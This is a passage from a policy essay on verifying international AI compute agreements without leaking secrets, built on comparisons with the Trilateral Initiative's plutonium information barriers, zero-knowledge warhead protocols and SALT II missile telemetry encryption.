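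But such outside evidence, like the power use and chip purchases discussed earlier, mainly shows capacity. Electricity use is an imprecise guide even to how hard the chips are working. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that the energy needed for each operation depends on the chip, its firmware and its cooling. The attestations also reveal that tens of thousands of chips are working together on one model.

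### Slower and less detailed reports

A fixed schedule would at least prevent a developer's decision to report from revealing information. Every covered cluster could send an attestation on the first day of the month, whether or not it was training anything. Similarly, the public ledger could receive an entry every minute, with dummy entries when no run was under way. If an auditor challenged a dummy entry, the developer could prove that the entry contained either a correct training step or no covered work, without showing which.

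The auditor would then need good evidence that idle periods were really idle, because otherwise a developer could hide training behind the dummies. Network taps that record all traffic might provide that evidence. How much warning time is lost depends on the schedule, and monthly reports would leave the other side uninformed for up to a month. They would also still reveal a change in the answer from "below" to "above".

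Wide bands hide the size of a run but not necessarily its speed. The thresholds in the 87,000-chip example are already a factor of ten apart. With only one threshold, at 10^26 FLOP, a rival would have no second crossing to compare, but it could calculate the same speed if it knew when the run had started. Wide bands therefore work much better if the starting date is also hidden.

In Daley's agreement, a state could declare only that a run above the threshold would start sometime in the next six months. The other side would still get advance notice, but it would not know whether it had days or months to respond. With only one threshold, it also could not tell a run just above 10^26 FLOP from one ten times larger.

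Delayed release need not weaken the evidence. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system for rival states in which the verifier initially receives only signed hashes of the records. The developer keeps the records and must later enter a random selection of them into a secure environment, which produces a disclosure in a format both sides have agreed on. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) also has network taps commit to a data center's traffic so that an auditor can challenge the record later. The developer can't alter the records in the meantime, so a late check can be as reliable as an early one.

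Delaying the attestations gives the other side less warning. Suppose the states release all attestations together every 90 days, and the 33-day run begins on the first day of such a period. The developer would have had the finished model for 57 days by the time the other side learned of it. The hashes can also undermine the delay. If the verifier receives more of them when a cluster is busy, it can see a run begin long before any attestation arrives. To prevent this, the developer would have to send the hashes at a constant rate or deposit them with the joint secretariat. The secretariat would help only if each government believed that its rival's officials there would keep the information from their own intelligence services.

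### Query budgets and noise

A query budget limits how many questions the verifier may ask. A budget of n yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^n possibilities. The five answers in the first table show that the budget would have to be small, since even two answers would let the rival narrow the range to a factor of 5.6.

The number of questions asked is a poor measure of disclosure because the answers to repeated questions can reveal overlapping information. Total compute never falls during a run, so the answer to "has it passed 10^26 FLOP?" can change only once, from no to yes. If the verifier asks every week for a year, the 52 answers can form only 53 patterns, so they convey at most 5.7 bits. Asking every day conveys at most 8.5 bits, and asking every month at most 3.7. A sensible budget would therefore let the verifier repeat one agreed question often but add very few new thresholds.

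A limit on questions per period restricts the verifier most when it has new grounds for suspicion, since it may have no questions left. A developer that knows the verifier has used all its questions knows it won't face another until the next period. The states could reserve some questions for emergencies, but a rival could then invent an emergency to obtain more information.

Adding random noise to the answers is another option. The strength of differential privacy, which Trask and colleagues recommended for protecting outputs, depends on a number called ε (epsilon). One answer can change the odds between two possible facts by a factor of at most e^ε. For a yes-or-no question, the developer can meet this limit by giving the true answer with probability

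e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

If ε is 1, the answer is true 73 percent of the time. The values of ε add up over a series of answers, a property called composition. With fresh noise every week, the total reaches 52 after a year, which is effectively no protection. If the fact has not changed during the year, a rival who takes the majority of the answers will be right more than 99 percent of the time.

To keep the total ε at 1, each weekly answer would need an ε of 1/52 and would be true only 50.5 percent of the time, which is barely better than a coin flip. More advanced composition rules require slightly less noise but allow a small chance that the protection fails. With 52 answers and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, each answer would still be true less than 51 percent of the time.

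A developer could instead choose its random answer once and repeat it every week. This stops the rival from averaging out the noise, but the answer can't change when the run passes the threshold, so the rival gets no warning. At 73 percent accuracy, more than a quarter of such answers would be false, and a government could blame the noise for any false report.

Random noise in a report's date is easier to accept, because the reported fact stays true. A random delay of up to 30 days would hide the speed of one run about as well as the longest delay in the earlier table. But if the developer trains many models on the same cluster and draws a new delay each time, a rival can average the results, and after 16 runs its error would be about a quarter as large as after one.

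### Reporting only violations

The monitors could also send the verifier only an alarm when something goes wrong. Cankaya would use this approach for the sensors that the verifier would install to check whether servers are emitting suspicious radio or acoustic signals.

Under a ban on large runs, a silent alarm would indicate that a state was complying. Every compliant state would produce the same silence, so its rival would learn nothing about runs below the limit. The method achieves much less in Daley's agreement, which permits large runs if a state declares them. An alarm could catch an undeclared run, but a compliant state would still have to reveal its plans in the declaration.

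Silence also provides little assurance unless the verifier knows that the monitor is working, since it might have failed or been disconnected. In Cankaya's wider system, the verifier would notice if the expected hashes or audit disclosures stopped arriving. An alarm system could similarly send a regular signal to show that it is still working. This signal would reveal nothing about training if dedicated equipment sent it at a constant rate, but if it stopped whenever the cluster lost power, the rival would again learn part of the outage record.

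False alarms are a harder problem. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run of about 10 million chip-hours would have between 100 and 1,000 silent data corruptions, which are hardware errors that change a result without anyone noticing. Each looks the same as deliberate tampering. Random sampling would miss most of them, but any it found would need an explanation. Cankaya suggests that the states agree in advance on a procedure in which disclosure increases at each step until the mismatch is attributed to error or malice. An honest developer could therefore have to reveal much more than usual because a chip malfunctioned.

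There may also be pressure to monitor more than the compute total. Cankaya expects that total training FLOP would give a verifier too little information to prevent covert AI development, and he wants evidence that can identify each workload. His system is meant to keep that evidence inside the monitored facility, but the rival would still receive verdicts on what the models were doing as well as how large they were. Each new kind of verdict would need its own analysis of what it reveals.

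### Testing for leaks in advance

Daley says a monitoring system would need "filterability", meaning that the compliance claim can be separated from everything else and the inspected party can check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. He wants a technical body to test how much information leaks when a verifier asks repeated questions and combines the answers with other data. He also wants limits on how long the verifier may keep what it learns.

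According to Daley, recent research on minimal disclosure measured and reduced leakage in six bounded verification tasks. His article does not name the study, identify the tasks or report how large the reductions were, so it gives little basis for judging whether the method would work for a training run. Daley says the research does not establish filterability for a whole regime facing a hostile state.

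A more relevant test would use a simulated year of attestations. One team of analysts could receive the attestations with satellite images, power data and company announcements, while another received only the outside information. Both would estimate the number of chips, the starting dates of the runs and the likely release dates of the models. The difference in their accuracy would show how much the attestations added, at least for analysts with those sources and methods. Simulating what a national intelligence service already knows would be harder. Daley notes that safeguards within the agreement cannot control what such a service infers from its other sources.

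## Plutonium thresholds in warhead inspections

Nobody has yet run a monitoring system like Daley's between rival states, but American and Russian weapons scientists faced a similar problem with plutonium in the 1990s. They built machines that gave yes-or-no readings on secret objects. They also had to decide where to set each threshold, and in one case they found a value that revealed no secrets.

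The Trilateral Initiative ran from 1996 to 2002 and brought together the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material. After the Cold War, the two states had more weapon plutonium than they needed and considered placing some of it under permanent IAEA monitoring. The IAEA would have to confirm that a sealed container held weapon plutonium, since a state could otherwise hand over something else and keep the plutonium.

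Much of this plutonium was still in weapon components, whose mass and shape were secret. The states also had a legal reason to keep inspectors from learning the designs. Mayhew points out in *Verification Is Possible* that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help others acquire nuclear weapons. The states could have converted the plutonium to an unclassified form first, but this would have been expensive and slow.

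In 1998 a team from the American weapons laboratories concluded that every standard way of measuring plutonium without opening the container would reveal classified information. The team's report, *Instrument Recommendations for Trilateral Initiative Attribute Verification Measurement Technologies* (Nicholas, Johnson and colleagues), recommended checking "attributes" instead. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, defines an attribute as a property that an instrument can report as present or absent without giving quantities. At a meeting in Obninsk, Russia, in March 1998, experts from the three parties to the Trilateral Initiative agreed on three attributes to develop first: the item contains plutonium, the plutonium is weapon-grade, and its mass is above a threshold.

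### Inside the information barrier

An information barrier consists of hardware and procedures that take a secret measurement and show the inspector only an agreed pass or fail. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes AVNG, the design that the Trilateral experts specified.

The host places the container in a shielded chamber with two detectors. One records gamma rays, which each isotope emits at characteristic energies. These show whether plutonium is present and the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. The other detector counts neutrons. Plutonium-240 atoms sometimes split spontaneously and release about two neutrons each time, so the rate at which neutrons arrive in groups indicates the mass of plutonium-240.

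The system needs both results to calculate the total mass. If the neutrons indicate 120 grams of plutonium-240, and the gamma rays show that this isotope makes up 6 percent of the plutonium, the total is

120 / 0.06 = 2,000 grams.

For a real weapon component, that number would be secret, so a simple computer inside the barrier compares it with the threshold and outputs only a yes or no. The computer has no hard drive and keeps measurements only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. The answer leaves through a data barrier, a one-way connection that carries only permitted signals, and a green or red light comes on outside. Operators control the machine with a few simple switches, and shielding blocks stray radio signals that might carry the secret data out.

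The system has two modes. In open mode, used for unclassified test pieces, the inspector can see the raw data on a screen. In secure mode, the inspector sees only lights that indicate yes or no. The security switches are separate from the detectors and the computers that analyze the data, so the measurement runs the same way in both modes. An inspector who has checked the results in open mode therefore has some reason to trust the lights in secure mode.

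A device called the security watchdog controls the power. If anyone breaks into the system while it is in secure mode, the watchdog cuts the power and the secret data disappear. The power cannot come back on until the system is in open mode again.

MacArthur adds in *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* that the best way to protect data is never to collect it. The designers of a related American system followed this advice by analyzing only a narrow band of gamma-ray energies, so that even a complete failure of the barrier would have exposed less.

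### The demonstration at Los Alamos

That related system was the main part of a demonstration for Russian officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico on 16 August 2000. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* (Avens, Doyle and Mullen, 2001) explains that the United States was helping to build a store at Mayak in Russia for up to 34 tons of weapon-grade plutonium. Congress wanted assurance that the plutonium came from dismantled weapons, but Russia classified the plutonium's mass and isotopic composition. The Americans therefore demonstrated the method to the Russians on an American pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon.

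*Proposed Attribute Measurement System (AMS) with Information Barrier* (MacArthur, Dransfield and colleagues, 2000) describes a demonstration that tested six attributes. The demonstration had to show that the system could measure a classified object without revealing secrets and that an inspector could check that the system was genuine.

| Attribute | Condition for a pass | What a pass says about a genuine US pit |
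|---|---|---|
| Plutonium present | Characteristic gamma rays stand out clearly from the background | Nothing new |
| Isotopic ratio | Less than 0.1 plutonium-240 for each unit of plutonium-239 | Nothing new, since the public US definition of weapons-grade is stricter |
| Mass | At least 500 grams of plutonium | Nothing new |
| Age | Plutonium dates from before 1 January 1997 | It predates an agreement that keeps newer plutonium out of weapons |
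| No oxide | The neutron and gamma-ray signs of oxide do not both appear | It is probably metal, as a pit should be |
| Symmetry | None of eight groups of detectors differs from their average by more than 15 percent | Its neutron output is roughly even on all sides |

The team first measured two unclassified objects in open mode, each of which should fail at least one test. One was an asymmetric stack of plutonium plates with too much plutonium-240, and the other was 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. The team then measured the pit in secure mode, and it showed the declared characteristics. The Russians chose the oxide to be measured again in secure mode, to see whether the lights agreed with the earlier results. Finally, the team showed that the system shut down when someone tried to breach the barrier.

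The failing objects were important because a machine that always shows green would also have passed the pit. These objects were unclassified, so providing this evidence didn't require revealing a secret.

The Russians saw one pit measured in one American laboratory, on equipment the Americans had built. The demonstration therefore provides little evidence of how well the system would have resisted cheating by the host.

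### Choosing the thresholds

*Attributes and Thresholds in Measurements for Transparency Initiatives* (Johnson, 2000) explains how the Americans selected the attributes. Each one had to help separate acceptable items from unacceptable ones, and an instrument had to be able to measure it in a reasonable time while collecting as little sensitive information as possible. Finally, the two sides had to be able to negotiate about the attribute. If the existence of a property is classified, a negotiator cannot propose a test for it, because the proposal would reveal that weapons have the property.

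Gallium met this condition because it was publicly known that weapon designers add it to stabilize plutonium metal. But the detectors could not clearly detect gallium even in unclassified samples that contained it, so the team dropped the attribute.

The United States has a public definition of weapons-grade plutonium, but Russia considered its own definition sensitive. An isotopic threshold based on the Russian definition would have revealed it, so the Americans set the threshold at a ratio of 0.1, which matched neither country's definition.

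The 0.1 threshold also made the test easier. Weapon plutonium generally contains at least 93 percent plutonium-239, so its ratio is at most 7/93, or 0.075. Johnson gives about 0.25 as typical of plutonium from power reactors. The measurement could be off by about 10 percent, which might turn 0.075 into 0.083 or 0.25 into 0.225, but neither change would cross the threshold. A threshold much closer to either ratio would sometimes have produced the wrong answer. But with the threshold at 0.1, plutonium slightly outside the American definition could pass.

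The reasoning behind the 500-gram threshold was simpler. It was already unclassified that every American pit containing plutonium contains at least that much. A Russian observer who knew this and believed the object was an American pit could be certain it would pass, so the green light conveyed 0 bits about the pit's mass. The light could still help persuade an observer who doubted that the object was a pit.

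"At least 500 grams" therefore works as a compliance claim, because every genuine American pit satisfies it. The public statement had already revealed a little about the whole American arsenal, and testing any number of pits revealed nothing more. An AI agreement could use the same approach. If a government had already announced that each of its declared clusters has at least 10,000 chips, a rival would learn nothing new about a particular cluster's size from proof that it meets this minimum.

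### The price of a low threshold

A threshold that reveals nothing about honest items is also easy for dishonest ones to meet. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that once the two sides have set the thresholds, the host knows exactly which forms of cheating will escape detection.

Suppose a pit contains 4 kilograms of plutonium. With a threshold of 500 grams, the host could remove 3.5 kilograms, make a smaller object from the rest and still pass the mass test. The other attributes might not stop this, because a small piece of old, symmetric, weapons-grade metal would meet them too. If the Mayak store received 34 tons of plutonium in 4-kilogram pits, it would hold 8,500 pits. The same number of 500-gram objects would contain only 4.25 tons.

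A higher threshold leaves less room for cheating but reveals more about genuine pits. The table is based on an inspector who considers any mass from 0.5 to 8 kilograms equally likely on a logarithmic scale. These are invented round numbers, not estimates of real weapons.

| Threshold | Plutonium a cheat could remove from a 4 kg pit | Range that remains for an honest pit | Information from a pass |
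|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 kg | 3.5 kg | 0.5–8 kg | 0 bits |
| 1 kg | 3 kg | 1–8 kg | 0.4 bits |
| 2 kg | 2 kg | 2–8 kg | 1 bit |
| 3.5 kg | 0.5 kg | 3.5–8 kg | 1.7 bits |

Göttsche and Kirchner (2014), in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, warn that the test loses its relevance if the threshold is too far from the true value to single out warheads. They suggest that the 500-gram threshold might also have allowed for measurement error, because shielding can make an item seem to contain less plutonium than it does. The publicly known minimum is enough to explain the number, but their concern about measurement applies to other systems.

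Sandia National Laboratories, another American weapons laboratory, built a portable system that estimated a minimum plutonium mass from gamma rays alone. Plutonium absorbs much of its own gamma radiation, so the detector mostly measures radiation from near the surface. Göttsche and Kirchner report that a solid ball containing 2,230 grams of plutonium-239 gave a reading of 290 grams. With a 500-gram threshold, the system would have rejected the ball even though it contained more than four times the required mass. Seager (2007) says in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* that the threshold may therefore have to be considerably lower than the actual mass. Part of the weakness of attribute tests comes from physics and would remain even if the host had no secrets.

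The Trilateral Initiative never adopted a single mass threshold for all items. In 2001 Langner and colleagues wrote that the parties had not yet defined the threshold and that it would most likely depend on the inventory. Mayhew describes a threshold for each facility. This would allow a stricter test wherever all the items were heavy, but the threshold itself would reveal information before any measurement took place. If one store had a threshold of 1 kilogram and another had a threshold of 3 kilograms, inspectors could infer that every item in the second store contained at least 3 kilograms of plutonium. They might also suspect that the two stores held different weapon designs. The host could hide this by using the lower threshold everywhere, but the test at the second store would then be weaker.

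### When an item fails

The zero-bit result applies only to a pass. If an observer thinks a genuine pit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, a red light conveys about 10 bits. The object might be a fake. If the observer has strong reasons to believe it is real, the red light instead suggests an unusual design, such as one with very little plutonium or an uneven shape.

Mayhew describes a green or red light for each requirement, so the inspector can see which test the item failed. Six lights can form 64 patterns, while a single light for the combined result can show only two. If a genuine item passes every test, the inspector learns the same amount either way. The combined light would therefore not disadvantage an honest host, and it would reveal less about the item if something went wrong, but the inspector would find the failure harder to investigate.

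Failures are already hard to investigate. Langner and colleagues report that two American prototypes had intermittent faults in secure mode but not in open mode. The team spent a long time looking for the causes because secure mode gave it no diagnostic information. As with the silent hardware errors in AI training, a fault can look like cheating. The team considered letting only the host read error codes on a private display, with a data barrier to stop the host from tampering with the system.

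A host could also measure its items privately before an inspection and withdraw any that failed. This would avoid an embarrassing red light, but the inspector might notice that some items never arrived.

### From the AVNG to a measure of leakage

The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002 without an agreement to monitor any plutonium, but American and Russian scientists kept working on the AVNG. A Russian weapons laboratory built a prototype under a contract with Los Alamos. The prototype's neutron counter had 164 detector tubes in three rings around a space for containers about half a meter wide and half a meter high.

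The scientists demonstrated the prototype in 2009 and continued testing it into 2010. According to Mayhew, the demonstrations satisfied Russian security officials. This is better evidence that a host state could accept such a machine than the Los Alamos demonstration was, because the Russian officials were protecting their own country's secrets. The IAEA would still have had to confirm for itself that the equipment was genuine.

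Engineers had designed these barriers by following sensible rules, such as keeping the electronics simple, but they had no agreed way to measure how much a barrier leaked. In 2020, Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, proposed one. Let X be the secret and Y the light that the inspector sees. A perfect barrier would satisfy

p(X | Y) = p(X),

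which means that the inspector's beliefs about the secret stay the same whatever the light shows. If they change, the average amount that the inspector learns is the mutual information, I(X; Y), in bits.

As with compute thresholds, this amount depends on prior beliefs that the host cannot know. Reinhardt and colleagues get around the problem by calculating the leak for every possible set of prior beliefs and using the largest result:

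I* = max I(X; Y).

The host and the inspector can calculate this together before any inspection if they agree on what the secret is and how the detector behaves.

The paper tests the idea on an imaginary treaty item containing a known amount of cesium-137 and a second isotope. The second isotope is either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88, and the host wants to keep secret which one it is. The detector records about 1,510 counts per second for an item with cobalt and about 1,450 for one with yttrium. Three kinds of fake give 1,020, 1,700 and 1,750.

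The researchers compared two barriers that show only "valid" or "invalid". The first accepts any count in a single window around the average of the two genuine values. The second has a separate window around each value. The second barrier leaked a lot about the hidden isotope at every width the researchers tried. The first leaked very little when its window was narrow, but it leaked nearly 0.8 of a possible 1 bit at one wider setting.

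The researchers suggest that a single narrow window might be a reasonable design for this example. But at their count rates, a window extending one standard deviation either side of the average would reject more than 40 percent of genuine items, so some of the protection comes from making the verdict unreliable.

Even a perfectly reliable verdict can reveal the isotope to an inspector with certain prior beliefs. Suppose the inspector is sure that the container holds either a genuine item with yttrium or a fake with cobalt. The inspector can then infer yttrium from "valid" and cobalt from "invalid". This can happen even when the barrier works correctly, because the inspector combines a true verdict with other information. Reinhardt and colleagues therefore conclude that a barrier can convey one fact without revealing anything about another only if the two facts are statistically independent.

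The 500-gram test fits this rule. If the inspector accepts that the item is an American pit, every possible mass produces the same green light, so I* is zero. If the inspector has doubts, the worst case is no longer zero, because a fake might contain less than 500 grams.

Reinhardt and colleagues tested their metric only in simulation. They suggest applying it to existing warhead measurement systems, which would show how the attribute thresholds perform against the worst-case observer.

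### Comparing warheads with a template

Inspectors can check whether a warhead matches a reference warhead, called the template, instead of checking whether it exceeds set thresholds. The host does not have to publish a minimum mass or an isotopic ratio, and cannot pass by meeting a lenient threshold. Glaser and colleagues add that this method can distinguish between warhead types and detect missing plutonium.

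Seager describes a Sandia system of this kind. It records the gamma rays from the reference item, divides them into energy bands and sets a tolerance for each. The tolerance is 1 percent for most of the important bands and 20 percent for one that naturally varies in plutonium. The system then signs this template digitally, using a key created from random numbers that both the host and the inspector supply. The inspector never sees the template but can later check that the host has not replaced it. The system still needs an information barrier because it holds a secret recording.

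Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted to avoid recording the secret at all. In their 2012 conference paper, they explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob inspects nine pairs and leaves one unopened. Alice pours one bag into each bucket of that pair, and Bob counts the totals. If each bag held 40 marbles and each bucket already had 7,312, he finds 7,352 in both. He learns that the bags match, but he can't work out from the total how many marbles came from each bag.

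The three researchers developed the method further in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Nature, 2014). A beam of fast neutrons passes through the warhead and hits an array of detectors, which would normally produce an image of the warhead's interior. Before the inspection, the host secretly preloads each detector with the negative of the expected image, so that the preload and the measurement add up to the same number at every detector.

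Suppose the target total at each point is 5,000 counts. The host preloads 3,200 counts at a point where the reference warhead would let 1,800 neutrons through, and 900 at a point where it would let 4,100 through. A matching warhead brings both totals to 5,000, give or take about 71 from random variation. If someone has removed plutonium and 2,300 neutrons pass through the first point, the total there is 5,500. The excess of 500 is about seven times the usual random variation.

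The inspector could have written down the uniform result in advance, so a pass satisfies the simulation test for zero knowledge. The array stores its counts as bubbles in a liquid or gel, which reduces the need for electronics that someone might tamper with.

The host could cheat by preparing a special preload for a fake warhead. To prevent this, the inspector decides at the last moment which array to use on which item. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five. With two items and two arrays, a cheating host who needs a particular pairing has a 1/2 chance of getting it in each round and a 1/32 chance of getting it in all five. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports a later experiment in which Philippe and colleagues compared objects without revealing sensitive information about them.

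A mismatch, however, can reveal a great deal. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) describes the problems a panel at Sandia found in the protocol in 2014. If the neutron beam never came on, the inspector would see the bare preloads of 3,200 and 900. Subtracting them from 5,000 gives the secret image, 1,800 and 4,100. A slightly misplaced warhead would reveal its edges, and very small errors in the same direction could add up over many inspections even if every measurement passed.

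This makes it difficult to show that the equipment can detect a fake. The Los Alamos team could safely measure plutonium oxide and get a red light, but here a deliberate mismatch would expose part of the preload. The panel suggested pooling the detector readings without their positions, so that the inspector could see that some were wrong but not where. It did not know whether the spread of the readings would still reveal something sensitive. The host could also check the result before showing it, but it could then withhold a failure, and the inspector's last-minute choice would be less useful.

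### What the template has to prove

The protocol proves only that items are the same. Marleau and colleagues observe that every item could pass even if all of them were empty containers. The inspector therefore needs at least one item that is known to be a warhead and is available at every inspection. The panel calls this item the "hidden authenticated standard" and found no way to do without it.

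A proof that an AI company is running the model a regulator tested earlier would have the same weakness. The company could prove that the two models are identical without publishing a threshold or revealing the weights, but the proof would be worthless if the company had given the regulator the wrong model to test.

The 2014 proposal would take the template from a deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. An inspector might still suspect that the host had installed a fake there in advance. The panel suggested letting the inspector choose several warheads at random from a large missile field and testing whether they all match. To cheat, the host would then need to have put identical fakes on many of its missiles, which would weaken its own deterrent.

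This procedure could reveal other facts about the arsenal. If the chosen warheads match, the inspector learns that those missiles carry the same design. If the host says it needs three templates, it probably reveals that the agreement covers three designs. Neither the neutron image nor the preloads contain this information, so the protocol cannot hide it. Before agreeing to the procedure, the host would have to decide whether the number of designs and their locations are secret.

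The inspector would also have to monitor the template continuously with seals and cameras, because a host that replaced it could pass any number of matching fakes. The two sides could instead check the template with an attribute test, but this would bring back the published threshold and its weakness. If the template needed only 500 grams of plutonium to pass, it could be missing any plutonium above that amount, and so could every warhead that matched it.

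## Missile telemetry from SALT II to New START

A missile on a test flight is harder to hide than a warhead, which its owner can seal in a container to control what an inspector sees. The missile's designers need to know how it performs, so instruments on board radio measurements, called telemetry, to the ground. A rival with a good antenna in the right place can record them too. From the 1970s, American officials relied on Soviet telemetry to check compliance with missile limits, and the two countries argued for years about how much of it the tester could encrypt.

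### What a missile test reveals

According to *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* (Robinson, 1979), a Soviet test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) produced about 50 channels of telemetry. An outsider who records them does not know at first what they mean. According to *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016), American analysts had to confirm that a signal was telemetry, connect it to a particular test and work out what the test was for. They then had to match each channel to an instrument on the missile and find out how the signal represented its readings.

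The most contested quantity was throw-weight, the useful weight that a missile can carry: its warheads, its decoys and the equipment that releases them. No instrument reports it directly, but an analyst can calculate it from the fuel flow and the acceleration. Suppose that a missile's last stage burns 40 kilograms of fuel per second. After 50 seconds it is 2,000 kilograms lighter, and the acceleration from its engine has risen from 20 to 30 meters per second squared, because the same thrust is pushing less mass. Thrust equals mass times acceleration, so if m is the mass that remains,

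20 × (m + 2,000) = 30 × m, which gives m = 4,000 kilograms.

If the fuel tanks are now empty and the empty stage weighs 1,000 kilograms, the throw-weight is 3,000 kilograms. (These numbers are invented.) Without the fuel-flow channel, the analyst would know only that the missile had lost a third of its mass. An American official quoted by Robinson worried that losing this channel would make it hard to determine a missile's range, throw-weight and launch weight.

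Telemetry was one of several sources of data on missile tests. Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper that defended the treaty's verifiability at a mock Senate hearing, describes radars, infrared satellites and ships near the impact area. These could follow a missile's path, identify new boosters and count warheads. The paper calls fuel-flow data "one way" of calculating throw-weight. Lowenthal (1982) is more cautious in *The START Proposal*, an analysis for Congress. He says radar and other sensors can observe multiple warheads, but that determining throw-weight requires more complete monitoring from launch to reentry and depends largely on intercepted telemetry.

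The monitor had many chances to collect telemetry while a missile was in development. Lowenthal cites testimony by Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, that a new missile needed 20 to 30 tests before its owner could consider it reliable. Missing a few would not have mattered much. But owners tested missiles less often once they were in service, so an analyst who had failed to measure one during development might wait a long time for another chance.

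The data used to check a treaty also help a military planner. In the example, a mass of 4,000 kilograms accelerating at 30 meters per second squared implies a thrust of 120,000 newtons. Dividing this by the fuel flow gives an exhaust speed of 3,000 meters per second, a basic measure of engine quality. The analyst gets this from the same two channels, even though the treaty might not limit engine quality. Other channels could help answer the questions Bernard lists about reliability, guidance, accuracy and development problems.

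The Mershon Center paper replies that verification needs less precision than military intelligence and covers only the characteristics the treaty limits. This is a good reason for a monitor to ask for less data, but asking for less doesn't help the tester much if the few channels the monitor needs also reveal other things.

### SALT II's rule on encryption

The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, signed in 1972, already banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification by "national technical means" (a country's own satellites, radars and antennas). It did not specify whether encrypting telemetry counted as concealment. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* (Humphrey, 1980) dates large-scale Soviet encryption to 1974. Robinson reports that the Soviet Union stopped encrypting for a time after the Americans complained, then resumed in later tests.

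SALT II, signed in June 1979, addressed telemetry explicitly. Article XV repeated the ban on concealment that impedes verification. A "common understanding" attached to the article let each side transmit telemetry by any method it chose, including in code. But neither side could deliberately deny telemetry to the other "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty".

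Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the American delegation, thought this was worthless. In *Engineer Memoirs*, he describes it as a "Catch 22". The Soviets promised not to encrypt information that the treaty's provisions covered, but they would not include the provisions the Americans wanted. Each provision they kept out of the treaty therefore let them encrypt more data. As Rowny remembers it, the American position had been to ban encryption completely.

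Rowny was right that the scope of the treaty determined what a tester had to show. Soviet negotiators, for example, said they could encrypt accuracy data because the treaty did not limit accuracy. But Rowny exaggerates when he says the Soviets would not put in any provisions. SALT II limited launch weight and throw-weight, so a tester that hid every channel needed to calculate them would have broken the rule. Rowny opposed the treaty and was recalling a negotiation he felt he had lost.

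Nobody outside the testing country could tell what an encrypted channel contained. The official in Robinson's article said that the Soviets used a one-time code, which was almost impossible to break. If 35 of 50 channels were in code, the Americans could not tell whether fuel flow was among them. They would know only that they had not found it in the other 15, which might mean that the Soviets had hidden it or that the analysts had misidentified a channel.

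The amount of encryption therefore did not settle whether a test broke the rule, since even one encrypted channel could be illegal if nothing else supplied the same information. Humphrey, a Republican senator and a strong critic of the treaty, cites reports that the Soviets encrypted more than 70 percent of the telemetry from a submarine missile test in January 1980, and he considers this a direct violation. It may have been, but encrypting that much could be legal if the remaining channels were enough to check the limits.

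The Soviets could also avoid broadcasting. Robinson describes a "tape bucket", a capsule that would record measurements on board and parachute to the ground. According to an American weapons expert, Soviet engineers had been working on one since discovering how much the United States depended on interception. Officials told Robinson that the draft treaty did not specifically prohibit the capsule, although the final wording against "deliberate denial" was broad enough to cover it in some circumstances.

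### What a complaint would tell the tester

Listing the channels that had to stay readable would have been the obvious way to fix the ambiguous rule, but it would have revealed which channels the Americans needed. The list would also have shown that they could intercept those channels, had matched them to the right instruments and could not get the same information from radar.

Suppose that the United States needed six of the 50 channels. There are 15,890,700 ways to choose six from 50, so if the Soviets initially considered them all equally likely, the list would convey

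log2(15,890,700) = 23.9 bits.

The Soviets could have guessed some of it, since any missile engineer would expect fuel flow to be useful. A complaint that one test's encryption "impeded verification" would convey far less, but it would also be much easier to dismiss.

The list could have helped the Soviets mislead the United States as well as hide things from it. In *Soviet test coding stymies U.S. monitoring efforts*, Gertz (1985) quotes Angelo Codevilla, an intelligence expert at Stanford's Hoover Institution, who asked how the United States could check whether the Soviets were passing it information through a channel they knew it monitored. A country testing a missile has a reason to make a fuel gauge read wrongly if it knows its rival relies on that gauge.

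Even a vague complaint can reveal which data matter if the side running the test chooses what to hide. If the Americans protested every time encryption covered a channel they needed, the Soviets could encrypt half the channels on one test, see whether the Americans protested, and halve the remaining possibilities with each further test. Six tests would identify one essential channel among 50. There is no evidence that the Soviets tried this. A rival could use repeated compute thresholds in the same way.

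Public reassurances can also reveal what a country is able to monitor. Lowenthal notes that critics often accused the Soviets of encrypting test telemetry to impede verification, but that American officials denied it had done so. Their denials helped defend the treaty in Washington, but also implied that the Americans either still had the telemetry channels they needed or had found another source. One official was even less careful with the press, telling Robinson that the United States had a secret way to determine the accuracy of Soviet missiles without telemetry.

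The two countries discussed complaints in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that met in private. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, told senators in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that its proceedings could become public only if both commissioners agreed. He thought this made the exchanges more candid. He also said that American complaints began with findings by US intelligence. Privacy did not help the Americans make these complaints without revealing their intelligence methods, because the Soviet commissioner heard the complaints and his government was the one from which they most needed to hide those methods.

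### What the diplomatic records show

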